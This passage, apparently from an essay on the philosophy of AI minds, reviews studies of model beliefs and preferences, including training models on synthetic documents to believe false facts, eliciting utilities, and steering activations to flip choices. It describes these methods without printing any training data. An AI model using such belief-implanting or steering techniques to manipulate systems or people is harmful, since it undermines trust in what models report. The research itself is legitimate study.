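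*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to get a similar effect without training a new model for every fact. The researchers kept about 200 to 500 synthetic documents per fact and trained a model on them, with the fact displayed at the start of the prompt. They wanted the model to believe whatever facts appeared there. They compared it with 25 models, each trained on 10,000 documents about one fact with nothing in the prompt.

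The new method worked better than putting the fact in an ordinary model's prompt. But the model didn't stick to the fact as firmly as the separately trained models did when someone argued against it over several turns of conversation.

It isn't obvious that more stubborn models behave more like believers. People also defend a claim they have read thousands of times harder than one they have just seen on a note. A believer ought to give way to good evidence, so a test of belief that uses push-back would have to vary the quality of the objections. A model that gave way equally to a sound argument and to "Are you sure?" would lack one of the connections between evidence and belief that we expect in a person.

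### Beliefs in a file, and beliefs about oneself

Some systems combine a language model with written records of what has happened and what to do next. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) calls these systems language agents. Its main example is a simulated town called Smallville, whose residents each have a file of observations, reflections and plans in plain English. The program selects the important and relevant entries and passes them to a language model, which writes the resident's plan for the day.

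One resident's file included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. She invited every other resident, asked what activities they would like, and adapted the party to their answers. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider sentences in the file the best candidates for her beliefs and desires. They argue that without the goal of a party, little would unify her conversations that day.

This resembles the sentence-storing program that McCarthy hoped would confirm his criteria. Here too, a stored sentence isn't a belief if nothing the resident does depends on it. But we can test these files more easily than we can test a person. We could change the date of the party in the file and see whether the invitations change.

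Someone who shares Shanahan's caution could say that the model is only continuing a story about a woman who plans a party. In an ordinary story, this predicts the same behaviour as saying that she wants the party to succeed. We could try to test the two explanations by telling the model that it is writing a farce, in which parties always go wrong. If the woman then started losing her invitations, the kind of story being written would explain her behaviour better than a want for a successful party.

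The evidence on models' beliefs about themselves is also mixed. Ward cites studies in which models could predict which questions they would answer correctly and could recognise some questions as unanswerable. This is close to the self-knowledge McCarthy wanted in a program that must find out what it doesn't know. In another study, models did better than chance on questions about themselves, such as when their training data ended, but much worse than the people they were compared with. As of 2025, Ward knew of no study that tested whether a model could evaluate its own goals.

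### Stable choices that may not be wants

Wants are harder to find with a probe than beliefs because there is no right answer to train the probe on, so researchers often start with choices. In a method from Mazeika and colleagues, a model repeatedly chooses between two outcomes, and the researchers find the utilities, or numerical values, that best fit its choices. The model should choose the outcome with the higher utility more often when the difference between the two utilities is larger. In a simple version, it would do so 84% of the time if they are one unit apart and 98% of the time if they are two units apart.

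Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, applied this method to seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The outcomes were policies, or lives saved among people of particular religions, people of particular nationalities, or animals of particular species. The 28 sets of utilities, one for each model and kind of outcome, predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices, and the worst set predicted 88.9%.

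This consistency is impressive because 40 outcomes form 780 possible pairs, so 40 numbers would summarise 780 choices. Earlier studies using such methods also found preferences that no trainer had intended, such as valuing people of some nationalities above others.

A model can choose consistently without wanting what it chooses. If it always picked the country whose name comes first alphabetically, its choices would form a perfectly consistent ranking. If we make it choose every time, we also can't tell whether it is indifferent. Zhou and Ackerman therefore tested whether the models would do better work for outcomes they ranked highly.

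Each model wrote essays, reports on technical failures and summaries of grant proposals, and translated Chinese into English. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each task, the model wrote one version when the outcome was from the top third of its ranking and another when it was from the bottom third. Three other language models, which couldn't see the outcomes, judged 8,400 such pairs.

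If the preferred outcomes motivated the models, the versions written for those outcomes should have won clearly more than half the time. They won 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance given the margin of error. The preferred outcome did not produce reliably better work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task.

The researchers also tested whether the quality of the work could change at all.

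| What the prompt changed | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong instruction to make an effort against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator against "skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The models could clearly do better, so we can't explain the null result by saying that they were already doing their best.

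Someone who thinks the models have these wants could say that the models didn't believe the sponsor was real. Under the principle of rationality, a want leads to effort only if the system believes that effort will help. This objection is fair, and the experiment didn't measure that belief. But the models did worse work when it would lead to something harmful, so they didn't simply ignore the outcomes, though training against harmful requests could explain that reaction without any belief about a sponsor.

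A professional translator may work equally hard whoever benefits, but we wouldn't conclude from this that she has no preferences. To apply McCarthy's test properly, we would also need to know how much people's writing improves when it serves a cause they prefer.

Other studies have found some effects on behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman report that Slama and colleagues found models' preferences were reflected in their advice about donations and in which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that models' persistence in a task that led to a donation depended on who would receive it. Persistence is closer than essay quality to what McCarthy meant by "trying". The evidence would be stronger still if a model looked for another route when an obstacle blocked a donation it preferred, but gave up when the donation was one it didn't prefer.

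Wording is a further problem when we ask models directly about their preferences. *Value Leakage* also used several wordings to ask models to rate activities from 0 to 100. One asked how much the model would like the *user* to do the activity, another asked how enthusiastic the model was about doing the activity itself, and a third asked it to imagine a free day. A person could sensibly answer these differently, since she may want her neighbour to go jogging without wanting to go herself, so a change in the rating isn't always inconsistent. But if a model's answer changes when only the order of the options does, there is little reason to ascribe the preference. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) randomised the order to guard against this.

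### Changing a preference from inside

Gilg and colleagues let models choose which of two tasks to carry out, so the choice had at least one immediate consequence. The 6,000 tasks included mathematics, coding, fiction and harmful requests. They estimated a utility for each task from the choices and trained a probe to predict the utilities from the model's activations. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the estimated utilities at 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B, where 1 would be perfect.

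A simpler explanation is that the probe only detects what a task is about. The researchers checked this by training another probe on a separate network that represents the content of text. That probe predicted the choices less well than the probes trained on the models.

While Gemma was choosing between two tasks, they then pushed its activations in the direction the probe associated with liking at the words for one task, and in the opposite direction at the words for the other. The probability that the model would choose a given task went from about 1% when they pushed against it to about 99% when they pushed in its favour. A random change of the same size had no effect. This experiment resembles McCarthy's test for a free action, although it changes something closer to a liking than to a belief about what to do.

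The preferences depended on the character the model was playing. Without instructions to play a character, the probe scored harmless tasks 4.52 points above harmful ones. With instructions to play an evil character, the probe scored harmful tasks 1.15 points above harmless ones. The scores from the probe on text content didn't reverse with the evil character, but they did in another test, when the model had instructions to lie.

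These results make it difficult to say what "the model" wants. The probe from the default assistant partly carried over to other characters, so the characters seem to share some machinery for preferring things. But Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign that they share an underlying set of preferences. This supports Keeling and Street on one point, since it gives no evidence of a player like Roberta behind the characters. It also suggests that we should ascribe most of these wants to a character in a conversation rather than to the network.

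The experiment's probe for preferences also separated true statements from false ones quite well, although nobody had trained it to do so. A probe intended to detect belief may therefore be measuring something else, such as approval, even if it separates true statements from false ones.

### Passed, failed and open

| Quality | Passed | Failed or mixed | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | In the Othello network, a state that tracks the board also controls the moves | Edited facts have some obvious consequences and lack others; the credibility of sources has little influence on learning | Whether models yield more readily to good arguments than to bare disagreement |
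| Want | Choices are consistent, and changing the activations changes them | Preferred outcomes don't improve the work, but some affect persistence | Whether a model looks for another route to a preferred outcome, and how people would do in the same tests |
| Belief about itself | Models can partly predict which questions they will answer correctly | They know facts about themselves less well than people do | Whether a model can evaluate its own goals |

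These results come from different models, so no single model has passed everything in the second column. The table has no row for knowledge. The Othello network seems to know the board, since it has correct information about the board and acts on it. For a chatbot, we would have to check each piece of information separately. Suggesting a suitable recipe in one conversation isn't enough to say that it knows Maya is vegetarian, because it may suggest that soup to everyone.

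### How much to claim

Philosophers draw very different conclusions from evidence of this kind. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini assess language agents against several theories of belief and desire. They conclude that the agents satisfy theories that require only a disposition to act as a believer would, or behaviour that we can interpret as rational. The main exceptions they note are theories that require conscious experience. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that the models themselves meet key conditions of several theories of representation, including causal theories and those based on function.

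Cappelen and Dever think that existing theories of content rely too much on how people come to have it, and that we should generalise these theories before applying them to AI. Beckmann and Butlin list Cappelen and Dever among those who argue that models really have mental states because it is useful to ascribe mental states to them. McCarthy would accept that this is useful but still ask whether each ascription passes his other test. The edited model shows why, since saying that it believes the Eiffel Tower is in Rome helps us predict its travel advice but misleads us about what it will say about Rome.

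DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, objects that interpreting systems this way ascribes too many mental states to them. Shanahan argued in 2022 that we shouldn't describe the language models of the time as having beliefs or knowledge. Ward quotes Shanahan's later observation that people learn language through physical interaction in a shared world, while a language model has no body. This gives us reason to doubt that a chatbot's "meat" has all the connections that Maya's has. But it is a weaker objection to a system that orders groceries, checks the delivery and sends back the bacon. It is best to consider the objection separately for each ability, as McCarthy recommended for mental qualities.

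In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers suggests that researchers could speak of "generalized" attitudes, which don't require a mind. He says that even a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature and has a goal for it in this sense. He hopes that researchers will eventually build a "thought logger" that lists such states as a system runs. For a chess program, an entry might give the goal of winning and an estimate that a certain move has an 80% chance of achieving it. In McCarthy's terms, the thought logger would be a belief predicate turned into a working program.

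In his work on LLM interlocutors, Chalmers uses the word "quasi-belief". A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer, whether or not it really believes anything. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) objects that such terms apply too easily. ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot that turned users' remarks into questions, would have a quasi-desire to know more about its users. The essay argues that the difference between ELIZA and a modern model doesn't feel like a matter of degree, and that we will eventually have to decide which quasi-beliefs are beliefs.

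McCarthy's method could answer part of this. ELIZA asked its questions by rule, and nothing in it depended on whether it had found out what it supposedly wanted to know. We can describe everything it did in plainer terms, so we needn't say that it wanted, or even quasi-wanted, to know anything. The prefix "quasi-" is also vague. If Maya tells her friend that the chatbot quasi-believes she is vegetarian, he learns that some of his usual expectations may fail, but not which ones. She would help him more by saying that it will leave meat out of her recipes for the rest of this conversation, but that he should check whether they use meat stock.
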